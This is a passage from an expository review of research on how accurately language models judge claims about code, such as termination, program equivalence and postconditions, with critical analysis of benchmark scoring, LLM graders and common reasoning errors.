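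Each program comes with three questions. For the transport program they are:

| Type | Question |
|---|---|
| Count the behaviours | How many distinct routing scenarios are there for sea transport under tensions, sanctions or war? |
| Analyse a condition | Can the program ever reject standard cargo by air, and if so, when? |
| Verify a property | Do a value over 100,000 and a deadline under 24 hours always trigger emergency routing on an approved air route? |

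Five language models answered by code reading: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok Code Fast 1. CodeLogician, which combines a language model with the verifier ImandraX, answered the same questions. Four smaller language models then graded the answers on seven measures, each from 0 to 1. These are the averages for code reading:

| Measure | What earns a high score | Average | Bearing on conditional claims |
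|---|---|---|---|
| Control flow | describing how branches, early exits and overrides interact | 0.746 | indirect |
| Decision boundaries | naming the exact constraints where behaviour changes | 0.695 | direct |
| Correctness of conclusion | the right answer for sound reasons | 0.635 | direct |
| Precision of constraints | the right threshold and the right comparison | 0.613 | direct |
| Edge cases | mentioning a large share of the unusual regions | 0.597 | partial |
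| Coverage | mentioning a large share of all regions | 0.490 | slight |
| Counting behaviours | getting close to the number of regions | 0.186 | none |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall score, 0.601, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.589. The weakest of the five models scored about 0.53. CodeLogician scored 1.0 on everything, so Lin and colleagues report that it closes a gap of more than 40 percentage points.

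The overall score weights all seven measures equally, although some are of little use to someone checking a conditional claim. Checking whether a claim is true doesn't require the number of regions. The air-freight proof, for example, needed only the longest possible flight time. Leaving out just the counting measure raises the average from 0.57 to 0.63. Coverage matters only where the premise holds, since a region that the premise excludes can't contain a counterexample.

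On the transport program, success on one type of question did not always carry over to another. All five language models found the two cases in which the program rejects standard cargo by air, a hurricane combined with either war or sanctions. But none came close to the reference count for sea transport. Lin and colleagues attribute the success to both rejection rules being stated outright in the code, without arithmetic. Answers to the air-freight question, which does require arithmetic, were mixed.

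### Scoring a count

ImandraX divided the sea-transport inputs into 117 regions. GPT-5.2 answered 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 14, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 answered 15, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60. There are 3 risk levels, 15 combinations of risk and weather, and 60 combinations of risk, weather and cargo type.

The benchmark converts each count into a score with this formula:

> score = 1 / (1 + log<sub>2</sub>(difference + 1))

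The difference is the distance between the answer and the number of regions. An exact answer scores 1 and an answer off by one scores 0.5. For the answer 3, the difference is 114. The base-2 logarithm of 115 is about 6.85, so the score is 1/7.85, or about 0.13.

Lin and colleagues chose a logarithm because they consider an error of several orders of magnitude worse than a small absolute one. But the formula takes the logarithm of the *difference*, which doesn't measure orders of magnitude. A formula that did so would use the ratio between the two numbers. In the last column, the logarithm of that ratio replaces the logarithm in the formula:

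| Answer, when the count is 117 | Difference | Benchmark's score | Score based on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 114 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 15 | 102 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 57 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| 110 | 7 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 116 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The benchmark's formula gives nearly the same score to an answer that is 39 times too small and one that is half the true count. It also penalizes the same relative error more in large programs than in small ones. An answer of 900 for a program with 1,000 regions scores 0.13, the same as an answer of 15 for a program with 117. The average score of 0.186 is roughly the score for an answer that is off by 20, which is a poor estimate for a program with 25 regions but an excellent one for a program with 1,000.

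The average score of 0.186 shows that exact answers were rare. Every exact answer scores 1, so even if all the others scored 0, only 18.6% could have been exact. The score doesn't mean that language models get 19% of counts right, or that their counts are typically 19% of the true number.

### What counts as one behaviour

A deeper problem with the counting question is that "scenario" has no single meaning. The transport program makes two yes-or-no decisions: whether to approve a route and whether to switch on emergency routing. If a scenario is a distinct combination of those decisions, there are at most four. If it is a distinct combination of risk, weather and cargo, there are 60. The reference answer of 117 is the number of ImandraX's regions.

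Even a simple rule can be counted in several ways. Suppose the weather and risk level make exactly one of the cost and time conditions true. Emergency routing needs three conditions out of four, so it now depends on the value and the deadline both being met. That could be:

- two behaviours, since emergency routing is either on or off;
- three paths, if the program checks the deadline only after the value condition has held;
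- four combinations, since each of the two conditions can be true or false.

If all 60 combinations of risk, weather and cargo worked like this, the total could be 120, 180 or 240.

The tool's settings, such as whether it merges regions with the same result, also change the count. Imandra's manual lists further options for removing regions that no input can reach, simplifying constraints and applying known facts. Its first example is a function that returns *x* + 1 if *x* is 1 or 2, and *x* − 1 otherwise. The source has two branches, but the decomposition separates *x* = 1 from *x* = 2. A language model that answered "two" would have described the function correctly but could still lose half the marks.

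Lin and colleagues could rightly reply that the thresholds make a real difference, as they do for hazardous cargo under sanctions, and that a tester who plans 15 cases will miss it. The answers they print support this. Gemini's answer of 60 left out the value and deadline thresholds, as did the simple products of categories. Identifying what an answer left out is more informative than scoring it, because it doesn't depend on 117 being the only correct count.

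The same difficulty affects two other measures. Coverage is normally the share of the tool's regions or categories that an answer mentions, although the graders use whichever of several methods gives the language model the highest score. The graders count a region as an edge case if it combines three or more constraints. The hazardous-cargo region combines six, although sea freight in clear weather is not unusual. A program with many settings will therefore have many "edge cases" that are ordinary combinations.

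### Partial credit

The measure closest to the subject here is correctness of conclusion. Its average of 0.635 looks like an error rate of 36.5%, but the graders had five marks to choose from:

| Answer | Mark |
|---|---|
| Right conclusion, sound reasoning | 1 |
| Right conclusion, flawed or incomplete reasoning | 0.75 |
| Partly right | 0.5 |
| Wrong conclusion, some relevant factors | 0.25 |
| Completely wrong | 0 |

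Many different sets of answers have an average of 0.635. Here are some extreme cases, each of which assumes that all right conclusions got one mark and all other answers got another:

| Mark for right conclusions | Mark for the rest | Share of right conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 85% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 77% |
| 1 | 0 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 51% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 27% |

The share of right conclusions could thus be anywhere from 27% to 85%. The real marks were surely more mixed, which narrows the plausible range, but we can't tell by how much from the average alone. The measure is also meant "particularly" for yes-or-no questions, so it may include marks for answers to other questions.

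Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues (2026) asked 20 language models the 15 questions in another benchmark, *RubberDuckBench*. The questions are about code from open-source projects, such as whether two ways of looking up a value behave differently in a particular function. Grok 4 had the highest average score, 69%, but even the best models answered at most 2 of the 15 questions completely correctly in every trial. Most of their points came from partial credit.

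Partial credit is reasonable if the answer is a starting point for a programmer, but a conditional claim that is nearly right can still be false. For example, the rubric for precision of constraints gives half marks to "at least 18" when the true threshold is "at least 20", even though 18 and 19 are counterexamples to the claim.

The rubric can also be too strict. It gives only 0.8 for writing "> 19" instead of "≥ 20", although the two mean the same for whole numbers. ImandraX rewrites constraints this way, turning a deadline under 24 hours into one of at most 23. A language model that quotes the code exactly could therefore lose a fifth of the mark if the grader applies the rubric literally.

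### Language models as graders

Language models also grade the answers, and they are smaller than the models they grade. A grader can compare each answer with CodeLogician's, so it doesn't have to analyse the program from scratch. But it still has to decide whether an argument is sound, which edge cases an answer mentions, and whether two differently worded constraints are equivalent.

Research on language models that judge code gives several reasons for caution. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) cites earlier work that found that language-model judges prefer long answers and their own answers, and reason poorly about mathematical questions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had language models choose the better of two pieces of code and varied only the wording of the prompt. On a task about unit tests, adding a distraction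 lowered the accuracy of a GPT-based judge from 77% to 63%. They also cite a study in which only the strongest judges agreed closely with human ratings, while smaller ones could look stable and still give different scores.

Judges can also differ greatly in how strict they are. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test in which twelve language models reviewed chip designs, and the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. Using four judges, as code-logic-bench does, reduces the influence of any single one but doesn't correct for a tendency they all share.

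None of these studies tested the graders of code-logic-bench, and grading against a reference answer is a different task from choosing between two programs. Checking a grader directly gives better evidence. *Solver to System* (2026), a study of code for physics simulations, used a judge stronger than the language models being assessed, and had a human expert assess 20 of the models' explanations without seeing the judge's verdicts. For one of the models, the judge found incorrect claims in 6 of 10 explanations, while the expert found them in only 4. This check showed that even a strong judge was somewhat too severe.

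### A perfect score by definition

The reference answers come from CodeLogician's own analysis, so its score of 1.0 doesn't measure its accuracy. A mistake in its formal model of a program would become part of the answer key, and a language model that read the code correctly would lose marks for giving a different answer.

Such mistakes are possible because a language model writes the formal model, and the proof doesn't cover that step. The benchmark can't show how often they occur in the 50 programs, since it has no second source for the answers.

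An independent answer key takes a lot of work. Mohammed and colleagues wrote small programs and tests to demonstrate the correct answer to each question and spent an average of 12 person-hours on each grading rubric, which is one reason they had only 15 questions. An easier check for code-logic-bench would be to run the Python programs on inputs from each region. This could expose wrong translations, though it couldn't prove that a translation is correct.

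Everyone on the author list works for Imandra, which sells CodeLogician and so also has a commercial interest in the results. Its product page, *Logical reasoning for AI coding agents*, shows "LLM + CodeLogician" at 100%, above a ranking of language models, and offers subscriptions from $25 to $799 a month. The company chose the programs, questions and measures, and several of the measures score exactly what region decomposition produces. A different company might have tested how well each approach handles code that calls outside services, where a language model can use its knowledge of those services and a verifier needs axioms.

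Lin and colleagues have a fair answer to part of this. Any benchmark needs reference answers, and a machine-checked proof is a better source of them than a vote among programmers. The air-freight answer is easy to confirm by hand. The researchers also published their data and scripts, so a sceptic can recheck them.

The criticism therefore casts doubt on the size of the reported gap much more than on its existence. A verifier with a faithful formal model can enumerate every region, and the five language models couldn't do so by reading the code. They were better at following branches than at stating exact thresholds or listing cases. This fits the transport example, where they did well on rules written out in the code and badly on combinations they had to work out. But each measure had a different rubric, so the sizes of the differences between the scores mean little.

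The results don't support Lin and colleagues' conclusion that these limits are fundamental to the architecture of current language models. The five models answered without running any code. A language model that can use Python could write a short script to list the 60 combinations and try values on both sides of each threshold.

### Later language models and the missing tally

By May 2026, Imandra had added one newer language model to its ranking:

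| Language model | Published paper | Product page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 64.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.1% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.9% | 61.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.2 points higher than its predecessor. That gain is small, given that GPT-5.2's score was 2.4 points higher on the product page than in the paper, with no change of version. Differences of this size may come from the grading as much as from the language models. All of these models are now well behind the best systems, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current systems can read code.

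The most useful number for conditional claims would be a simple count of how many of the 50 property questions each language model answered correctly, but Lin and colleagues don't report it. The public repository, Imandra's *code-logic-bench*, has files with the answers and scores for every program, so readers could make the count by comparing only the yes-or-no verdicts.

Fifty questions would still give only a rough estimate. If a language model got 40 of them right, its true success rate on such questions could easily be anywhere from 67% to 89%, so a lead of two or three questions over a competitor would not show that it was better. The tally should also count wrong "no" and wrong "yes, always" answers separately, because a wrong "no" usually comes with a supposed counterexample that a programmer can run and find to be harmless, whereas a wrong "yes, always" gives the programmer nothing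 to run.

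## Language-model verdicts on termination, equivalence and postconditions

The answer key of code-logic-bench came from one of the systems it scored. Other studies get their correct answers from other sources, such as a competition's published verdicts, test runs, or the method that produced the programs. In most of these studies, the questions cover every input or every run of a program, as a conditional claim does. Success rates range from nearly perfect to below 10%.

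### Does the program always stop?

One of the simplest claims about all inputs is that a program eventually stops, whatever it receives. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, put this question to language models for 2,328 C programs from SV-COMP 2025, the software verification competition. About two thirds of the programs always stop, and the rest run forever on at least some inputs. Slightly shortened, one of them reads:

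```c
int i = any_integer();
while (i < 0) {
    if (i != -5)
        i = i + 1;
}
```

If `i` starts at −5 or below, it reaches −5 and stays there, so the loop never ends. The loop ends if `i` starts at −4 or above.

A language model could answer "always stops", "can run forever" or "unknown". If it answered "can run forever", it also had to supply a witness, here a graph of the steps that the endless run repeats. The verifier UAutomizer then accepted or rejected the witness. Sultan and colleagues used the competition's scoring, which penalizes wrong verdicts heavily. They collected 20 answers per program and scored the model first on a single answer, then on a combined verdict from ten answers, which was given only if all the answers other than "unknown" agreed.

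| | Single answer | Unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

The competition's top three tools scored 3,685 (PROTON), 3,334 (UAutomizer) and 2,219 (AProVE). GPT-5 would therefore have come second with voting and third without it. Qwen3-32B gained far more from voting because its answers often varied between attempts, and the vote turned those cases into "unknown", which loses no points.

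GPT-5 led UAutomizer by only 186 points, and a single extra mistake could have reversed their order. The competition gives four categories of programs equal weight, although the smallest has 34 programs and the largest 1,822. Wrongly judging that a program always stops therefore lowers the score by about 550 points in the smallest category and about 10 in the largest.

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is a steadier measure. GPT-5's single answers scored 0.98 for programs that always stop and 0.97 for the others, which corresponds to roughly 50 mistakes among the 2,328 programs, or about 2%.

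GPT-5 was much worse at justifying its verdicts. When it correctly answered that a program can run forever, UAutomizer accepted only 41% of its witness graphs. The competition uses several validators and a witness needs acceptance from only one, so the official rate might have been higher. But GPT-5 made no formatting errors, and most of the rejected graphs did not describe an endless run.

For example, CWM, an open-weight language model from Meta, correctly predicted that the loop above never ends if `i` is −5 or less. When asked to draw a graph instead, it produced one with an endless run through the line that adds 1. No run can repeat that line forever, because `i` soon reaches −5 or 0.

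Sultan and colleagues tried both formats on 40 short programs with at most two inputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated the right condition in 87% of its attempts and drew a valid graph in 80%. A condition such as "runs forever whenever *i* ≤ −5" is also easier for a person to check than a graph, and an SMT solver can compare it with a known answer even if the two are worded differently.

GPT-5 had more trouble with longer programs. The programs it wrongly declared safe averaged about 13,500 tokens (word fragments), while those it judged correctly, with a valid witness where necessary, averaged less than 5,000. It made almost no mistakes on the groups of programs about simple loops, arrays and recursion, but it failed on 15% of a group based on multi-threaded code, mostly through false alarms.

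### Could the answers have leaked?

SV-COMP publishes its programs together with the expected verdicts, so a language model may have seen both in training. Sultan and colleagues doubt that this explains their results. They point out that accuracy fell as programs got harder, that many witnesses were invalid, and that GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, did poorly.

These observations don't rule out a leak. A language model that remembered only that a program runs forever would give the right verdict but struggle to produce a witness, as observed. Stronger language models may also remember more of their training data, so weaker models' poor results fit either explanation.

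The 40 conditions are better evidence against a leak, since nobody had published the answers in that format. But those programs were short and easy. A more decisive test would be to edit programs so that the right verdict changes. In the loop above, replacing `-5` with `5` makes it always stop. A language model that relied on memory would tend to repeat the old answer. Without such a test, 2% is probably too low an estimate of the error rate on unfamiliar code.

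### Does the postcondition hold?

Lahiri had a language model judge the same 206 short Python programs he tested his verifiers on, half of them correct and half faulty. The model was GPT-5.6-Sol, OpenAI's flagship when he ran the experiments in 2026 and newer than the language models in the other studies. It read each program, its postcondition and the input assumptions from the task description, then decided whether the program satisfies the postcondition. It gave a verdict on every program and was right on 148, or 72%.

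That average hides a large difference between the two possible answers:

| Judge's answer | Correct programs | Faulty programs | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Holds" | 47 | 2 | 96% |
| "Violated" | 56 | 101 | 64% |

The judge missed almost no faults but rejected more than half of the correct programs. The estimate of 96% is based on only 49 "holds" answers, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 86% to 99%. Lahiri's verifier pipeline was right in 92% of its verdicts on the same programs, but it gave no verdict on 78 of them.

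Some of the rejections may have been justified. One program combines two strings of 0s and 1s, and its postcondition requires the result to be the same length as each of them. No program can satisfy this if the strings differ in length, and the task description doesn't exclude that case. Another program computes 2<sup>*n*</sup> modulo *p*. Its postcondition requires a result that is at least 0 and less than *p*, which is impossible if *p* is negative. The benchmark labels both programs as correct, so it would count a rejection based on these inputs as an error.

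They are among the six supposedly correct programs that Lahiri's pipeline refuted. Even if the judge rejected all six, it still rejected 50 of the other 97 correct programs. The pipeline may have missed other debatable labels. Lahiri doesn't analyse the judge's reasons, so we can't tell how many rejections came from an overly literal reading and how many from plain mistakes.

Familiarity with the code evidently didn't prevent the rejections. The programs come from HumanEval, which has been public since 2021, and the correct ones are its reference solutions. A language model could memorize such a solution and still misjudge whether it satisfies a particular postcondition.

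### Do two programs always agree?

Two programs are *equivalent* if they give the same result for every input. Programmers rely on equivalence when they tidy up code or make it faster without changing what it does. *EquiBench* (2025) is a benchmark of 2,400 program pairs, half of them equivalent, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. *Language Models for Program Reasoning and Optimization* (Wei, 2026) reports the results of 19 language models, the newest from April 2025.

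| Programs | How equivalent versions differ | Best accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | one lacks code that can never run | 76% | 49% |
| CUDA, for graphics processors | reorganised loops and memory use | 64% | 53% |
| x86-64 machine instructions | one is an aggressively optimised version | 85% | 67% |
| Python contest solutions | different algorithms | 89% | 69% |
| Python contest solutions | different variable names | 97% | 78% |
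| Python contest solutions | different algorithms and names | 89% | 69% |

OpenAI's o4-mini had the best overall accuracy, 82%. Renamed variables caused it little trouble because renaming doesn't change the program's structure. In the C category, however, the language model has to work out whether any run can reach the missing code. For example, one condition compares the memory addresses of two different variables and can never be true, so the code that depends on it never runs.

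On CUDA and x86-64 programs, the language models for which Wei gives separate figures had the same bias as Lahiri's judge. They often called equivalent programs different. For o3-mini, the percentages translate into these counts:

| | "Equivalent" was right | "Different" was right |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 55 of 74 times | 181 of 326 times |
| x86-64 | 139 of 140 times | 199 of 260 times |

Wei also found that the more alike two programs looked, the more often language models called them equivalent, whether or not they were. This tendency makes the verdicts more accurate when variables have been renamed, but less accurate when a CUDA program has been heavily reorganised.

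The labels are more reliable for x86-64, where an optimiser formally verified each equivalent pair, than for the contest categories. In those categories, Wei treats two solutions as equivalent if the contest's judging system accepted both, which normally means only that they passed its tests. The contest programs also come from a public collection made for training AI systems, which may partly explain the higher scores.

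### Structured arguments

EquiBench's standard prompt allows only "Yes" or "No" answers. Having the models reason step by step barely changed the results, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 62.5%. Ugare and Chandra (2026) had more success in *Agentic Code Reasoning* with a stricter format they call *semi-formal reasoning*.

They gave an AI agent two patches, which are proposed changes to a codebase, for the same bug. The agent had to decide whether both would lead to the same test results. It could search and read the codebase but not run it. In the semi-formal version, the agent also had to fill in a template with:

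- what each patch changes;
- whether each test passes with each patch, with a trace of the execution;
- a counterexample if the results differ;
- a conclusion that follows from these entries.

Two patches for the web framework Django show how this can help. Both try to print the last two digits of a year:

```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]   # patch 1
return "%02d" % (self.data.year % 100)      # patch 2
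```

For the year 476, both patches seem to return "76", and without the template the agent called them equivalent. With the template, it looked up `format` and found that Django defines its own function of that name in this file. That function expects a date instead of a number, so the first patch crashes.

Ugare and Chandra tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 170 pairs that they had selected to be difficult. The template raised its accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%. Their percentages imply that 100 pairs were equivalent and 70 were not, which lets us separate the two kinds of mistake:

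| | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pairs called different | 22 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| Different pairs called equivalent | 15 of 70 | 12 of 70 |
| Average number of steps | 10 | 28 |

The template removed most of the false alarms but only three of the 15 missed differences. The missed differences matter more to anyone who wants to replace one version with the other. Even with the template, 12 of the agent's 105 "equivalent" answers were wrong.

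Accuracy was higher on 200 patches, half of them correct, that another AI agent had written for real bugs. Claude Opus 4.5 compared each patch with the official fix and was right 93% of the time with the template and 87% without it. A single reply without exploration of the codebase was right 86% of the time. Ugare and Chandra drew these patches at random, so the sample probably contains more obvious cases than the 170 selected pairs.

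The template's benefit depends on the language model and the task. On RubberDuckBench's questions about code, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 78.3% to 87.0% but Claude Sonnet 4.5's only from 84.2% to 84.8%.

The 93% accuracy is also for a weaker claim than EquiBench's. Ugare and Chandra count two patches as equivalent if they have the same results on the existing tests, even if they differ on other inputs. The bugs come from a public benchmark, so language models may have seen the fixes in training. As Ugare and Chandra note, any such exposure should affect both prompts alike, so the gain from the template is more trustworthy than the 93%.

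### Programs with several threads

Claims about concurrent programs have to hold for every order in which the threads' instructions can take effect. Here `x` and `y` start at 0, and each thread writes one variable and reads the other:

```
thread 1:   x = 1;   a = y;
thread 2:   y = 1;   b = x;
```

The claim is that `a` or `b` is 1 at the end. It is true if every instruction takes effect in the written order, because the last read comes after both writes. But many processors let a read overtake an earlier write to a different variable. Both reads can then happen before either write takes effect, which leaves `a` and `b` at 0. Rules that allow this reordering are called *relaxed memory*.

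Jain and Purandare (2025), in *Assessing Large Language Models in Comprehending and Verifying Concurrent Programs*, asked five language models about 25 small programs of this kind. None of the programs' assertions can fail if instructions take effect in order, but 14 can fail under relaxed memory. GPT-4's answers hardly changed between the two settings:

| | Assertions that can fail | GPT-4 said "can fail" | Accuracy |
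|---|---|---|---|
| Written order | 0 of 25 | 22 times | 12% |
| Relaxed memory | 14 of 25 | 21 times | 72% |

Its accuracy rose sixfold mainly because its usual answer was right more often. GPT-4o recognised more of the safe programs, and its accuracy fell from 80% when code ran in the written order to 56% under relaxed memory.

These language models are old. *Assessing Large Language Models in Verifying Concurrent Programs*, a 2026 version of the study by Jain and Purandare, adds newer ones. GPT-5 did best when operations ran in the written order, and OpenAI's o1 did best under relaxed memory, which allows reordering, but none of the language models handled reordering reliably.

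*DRPBench* tests whether language models can find data races, in which two threads access the same variable without coordination and at least one changes it. Its 1,003 programs come from SV-COMP, like those in the termination study. Gemini 3 had the best F1 score, 0.75, and most of the 15 language models scored below 0.60. These scores may be lower than GPT-5's 0.97 for programs that never terminate partly because DRPBench requires the exact variable and lines of code, while GPT-5's score required only the right verdict.

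### Finding a counterexample

In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) collected 324 faulty solutions to programming contest problems. For each one, a language model had to write a short program that prints a valid input on which the solution fails. Checking the result only requires running the faulty solution and a correct one on that input and comparing their outputs.

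The best language models found a counterexample for fewer than one in ten solutions. OpenAI's o3-mini found one for 8.6%, although its contest rating suggests that it could solve about 49% of the problems itself. Giving it a correct solution for comparison raised its success rate only to 9.3%. Being able to run code up to ten times before answering did not help o3-mini, but it raised DeepSeek-R1's rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

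Sinha and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases. They preferred solutions that had passed all the organisers' tests before another contestant broke them, and they discarded 58 solutions that failed on randomly generated inputs within a minute. Both random testing and language models would do better on ordinary bugs than these figures suggest. The language models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

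### Why the figures differ so much

Some of the variation comes from the mix of true and false claims. Suppose that Lahiri's judge always accepts 46% of correct programs and rejects 98% of faulty ones, as it did in his test. Its accuracy then depends on how many programs are faulty:

| Share of faulty programs | Overall accuracy | "Holds" is right | "Violated" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 99.5% | 17% |
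| 50% | 72% | 96% | 64% |
| 90% | 93% | 72% | 94% |

The same judge could thus look almost useless or excellent, depending on how much of the code is faulty. In mature code with few faults, five in six of its "violated" answers would be wrong. In a batch of mostly faulty code, more than a quarter of its "holds" answers would be wrong. To apply a published accuracy figure to other code, we need to know the error rates for true and false claims separately.

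Results also depend on the evidence required. A language model can guess a verdict from a general impression of the code, and random guesses are right half the time on a balanced benchmark with two possible answers. A random guess at a witness or counterexample is almost never right, because it has to fit the program exactly. This is why GPT-5 could judge 98% of programs correctly and still fail to support most of its "can run forever" verdicts.

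Some claims also require more reasoning than others. Finding one loop that never exits is enough to show that a program can run forever. Comparing two versions of a CUDA program requires matching whole computations that may have few lines in common. Threads make this harder, because two threads with ten instructions each can interleave in 184,756 ways, even if the instructions within each thread stay in order. A verifier can treat these possibilities systematically, while a language model that reads the code has to identify which ones matter.

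Finally, the studies used different language models. On the same termination programs, the F1 score for endless runs was 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.97 for GPT-5, a larger gap than between many of the tasks. EquiBench's best result, 82%, comes from a language model older than GPT-5, so we can't conclude that equivalence is harder than termination. Lahiri's 72% also doesn't mean that language models have become worse, since GPT-5.6-Sol answered different questions about different programs. A fair comparison would test the same language model on all these tasks, with as many true claims as false ones in each.

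## How a language model's reading of code goes wrong, and how to spot it

Language models repeatedly make certain mistakes when they read code, and their written answers often show signs of these mistakes. Newer models have surpassed most of the models in the examples below, so the examples are a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it does.

### Missed bounds

The air-freight claim is true because no air route takes longer than 24 hours, so a valuable, urgent shipment always meets a third condition. When Lin and colleagues put the question to five language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly. Grok Code Fast 1 answered "no", reasoning that a route costing exactly 1,000 fails the cost condition and leaves only two conditions true. It was right about the cost but did not account for the flight time.

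Claude Opus 4.5 made the same mistake at first. It worked out that a flight through a storm to a war zone costs 6,000 and concluded that emergency routing could stay off. Then it multiplied the base time of 8 hours by the largest factor, 3, found that no flight can reach 72 hours, and changed its answer. Lin and colleagues don't report Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer.

Grok gave a single number instead of a shipment, which is the warning sign in its answer. A counterexample has to specify everything the program reads, including the weather, the risk level, the value and the deadline. Anyone who fills in those details can also calculate the flight time and see that the supposed counterexample fails.

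A reader has to calculate the 24-hour maximum from the code, whereas the rejection rules for standard cargo, which all five language models found, are written out.

A missed bound can also lead to a wrong "yes". In the variant with a base time of 24 hours, a storm brings the flight time to exactly 72 hours and the claim fails. A language model that assumed flights are short would miss this.

### Evaluation order, missing cases and misleading names

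Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, describe the mistakes of an AI agent that searched and read code using Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. One question was about a C++ function that looks for a character in a string, beginning at position `start`:

```c
unsigned len = strlen(str);
for (unsigned i = start; str[i] != 0 && i < len; i++)
```

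In several runs, the agent wrongly said that it is always safe to read `str[i]`, reasoning that `i < len` keeps `i` within the string. The program evaluates `&&` from left to right, so it reads `str[i]` before it checks `i`. The string "cat" has letters at positions 0 to 2 and a zero at position 3 that marks the end, so the program reads beyond the string if `start` is 4. Sistla and colleagues call the read unsafe from `start = len`, which is 3 here, but that is one too low because position 3 still belongs to the string.

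In its wrong answer, the agent explained what each condition does but not which one the program checks first. Asking it to trace the loop with `start` set to 4 would have been a good test.

Another question was whether this function, slightly rewritten here, is safe if `len` is the size of the buffer `buf`:

```c
char read_at(char *buf, int len, int i) {
    return i < len ? buf[i] : 0;   /* buf[i] if i < len, otherwise 0 */
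}
```

The agent described the comparison as a check that the index is within the bounds of the buffer, but the code checks only the upper bound. An index of −1 passes the check and makes the function read memory before the start of the buffer. The function also fails if `buf` is a null pointer.

In another run, the agent mentioned both problems, and Sistla and colleagues label that answer correct. But a correct verdict doesn't guarantee that every step behind it is correct. The answer includes the false claim that a non-negative index passes the check when `len` is negative. If `len` is −5, for example, an index of 0 fails because 0 is not less than −5.

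In a third example, one version of a program made a call to `has_value()` and the other to `IsEmpty()`. The agent judged the versions equivalent because it assumed that, by C++ convention, the two functions were opposites. But a variable that holds an empty piece of text has a value and may also count as empty. The agent repeated the mistake even after it received both definitions. Phrases such as "by convention" or "typically" often mean that a language model is guessing what a function does.

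Claude Opus 4.5 made similar guesses in Ugare and Chandra's tests, and not only about Django's `format`. When it couldn't see a library's source code, it inferred the behaviour from function names. In other cases it noticed a real difference between two patches but wrongly dismissed the difference as irrelevant to the tests. For one question it carefully traced five functions and found a problematic input, but missed that later code already handled that input. A long trace is therefore weak evidence that the model has checked everything relevant.

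### Predicting one run is not judging all runs

Many studies test whether a language model can predict what a program returns for one particular input, which is a different skill from judging a conditional claim. Someone who correctly predicts a 20% discount on a premium order for 250 may still be wrong about an order for exactly 100. Conversely, someone can settle the air-freight claim without predicting the exact cost or time of any shipment.

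CRUXEval is a widely used benchmark for predicting single runs of short Python functions. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested whether models still score highly on it after changes that shouldn't matter to a reader who understands the code. They altered each input to create ten new ones. Separately, they rewrote the code without changing its behaviour, such as by turning `for` loops into `while` loops, and replaced variable names with unrelated ones.

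| | Original | New inputs | Rewritten code | New names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97% | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | 96% | 98% |

GPT-5.2 lost about 20 points or more each time, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. Oddly, the small GPT-5 Nano beat a newer flagship from the same company. Spiess and colleagues used the default settings for all three, so the models may have done very different amounts of reasoning on each question.

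GPT-5.2's accuracy on the *original* programs and inputs also fell, from 99% to 76%, with a reworded prompt that included an instruction to pay attention to data types and errors. We would expect this drop if the published questions and answers were in its training data, though other explanations are possible.

GPT-5.2 predicted every output correctly for only 56% of the programs. If its mistakes were spread at random, that figure would be about 10%, since 0.8<sup>10</sup> is roughly 0.1. Instead, the mistakes were concentrated in certain programs, where it got more than 40% of the inputs wrong on average. This suggests a quick test, which is to have the language model predict a few outputs of the program in question and then run the program. A wrong prediction leaves little reason to trust the model's conclusion about all inputs.

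Language models can overlook crashes. For inputs that made a program stop with an error, GPT-5.2 predicted the right error only 15% of the time. The standard prompt asked for an output value and didn't mention errors. When Spiess and colleagues added an instruction and an example about errors, the figure rose to 81%. Someone who asks whether a function "always returns a positive number" should therefore also ask whether it can fail to return, for example by crashing.

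Code from real projects is harder for language models than CRUXEval's short functions. *CodeSense* (Roy, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on code from 744 projects, and one 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was 37% accurate, down from 75% on CRUXEval. Calls to library functions were the hardest statements to predict, and the models also struggled to keep track of values in loops. They were better at predicting a range than an exact value, though only when given worked examples. This is encouraging because many conditional claims need only a bound, but all the models tested are now old.

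*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reports that AI agents that work on code are also sensitive to how the surrounding code is structured, and that the ranking of language models by robustness can change when they run inside a different agent. A language model's robustness score may therefore not apply to a coding tool built on it.

### Habit over stated rules

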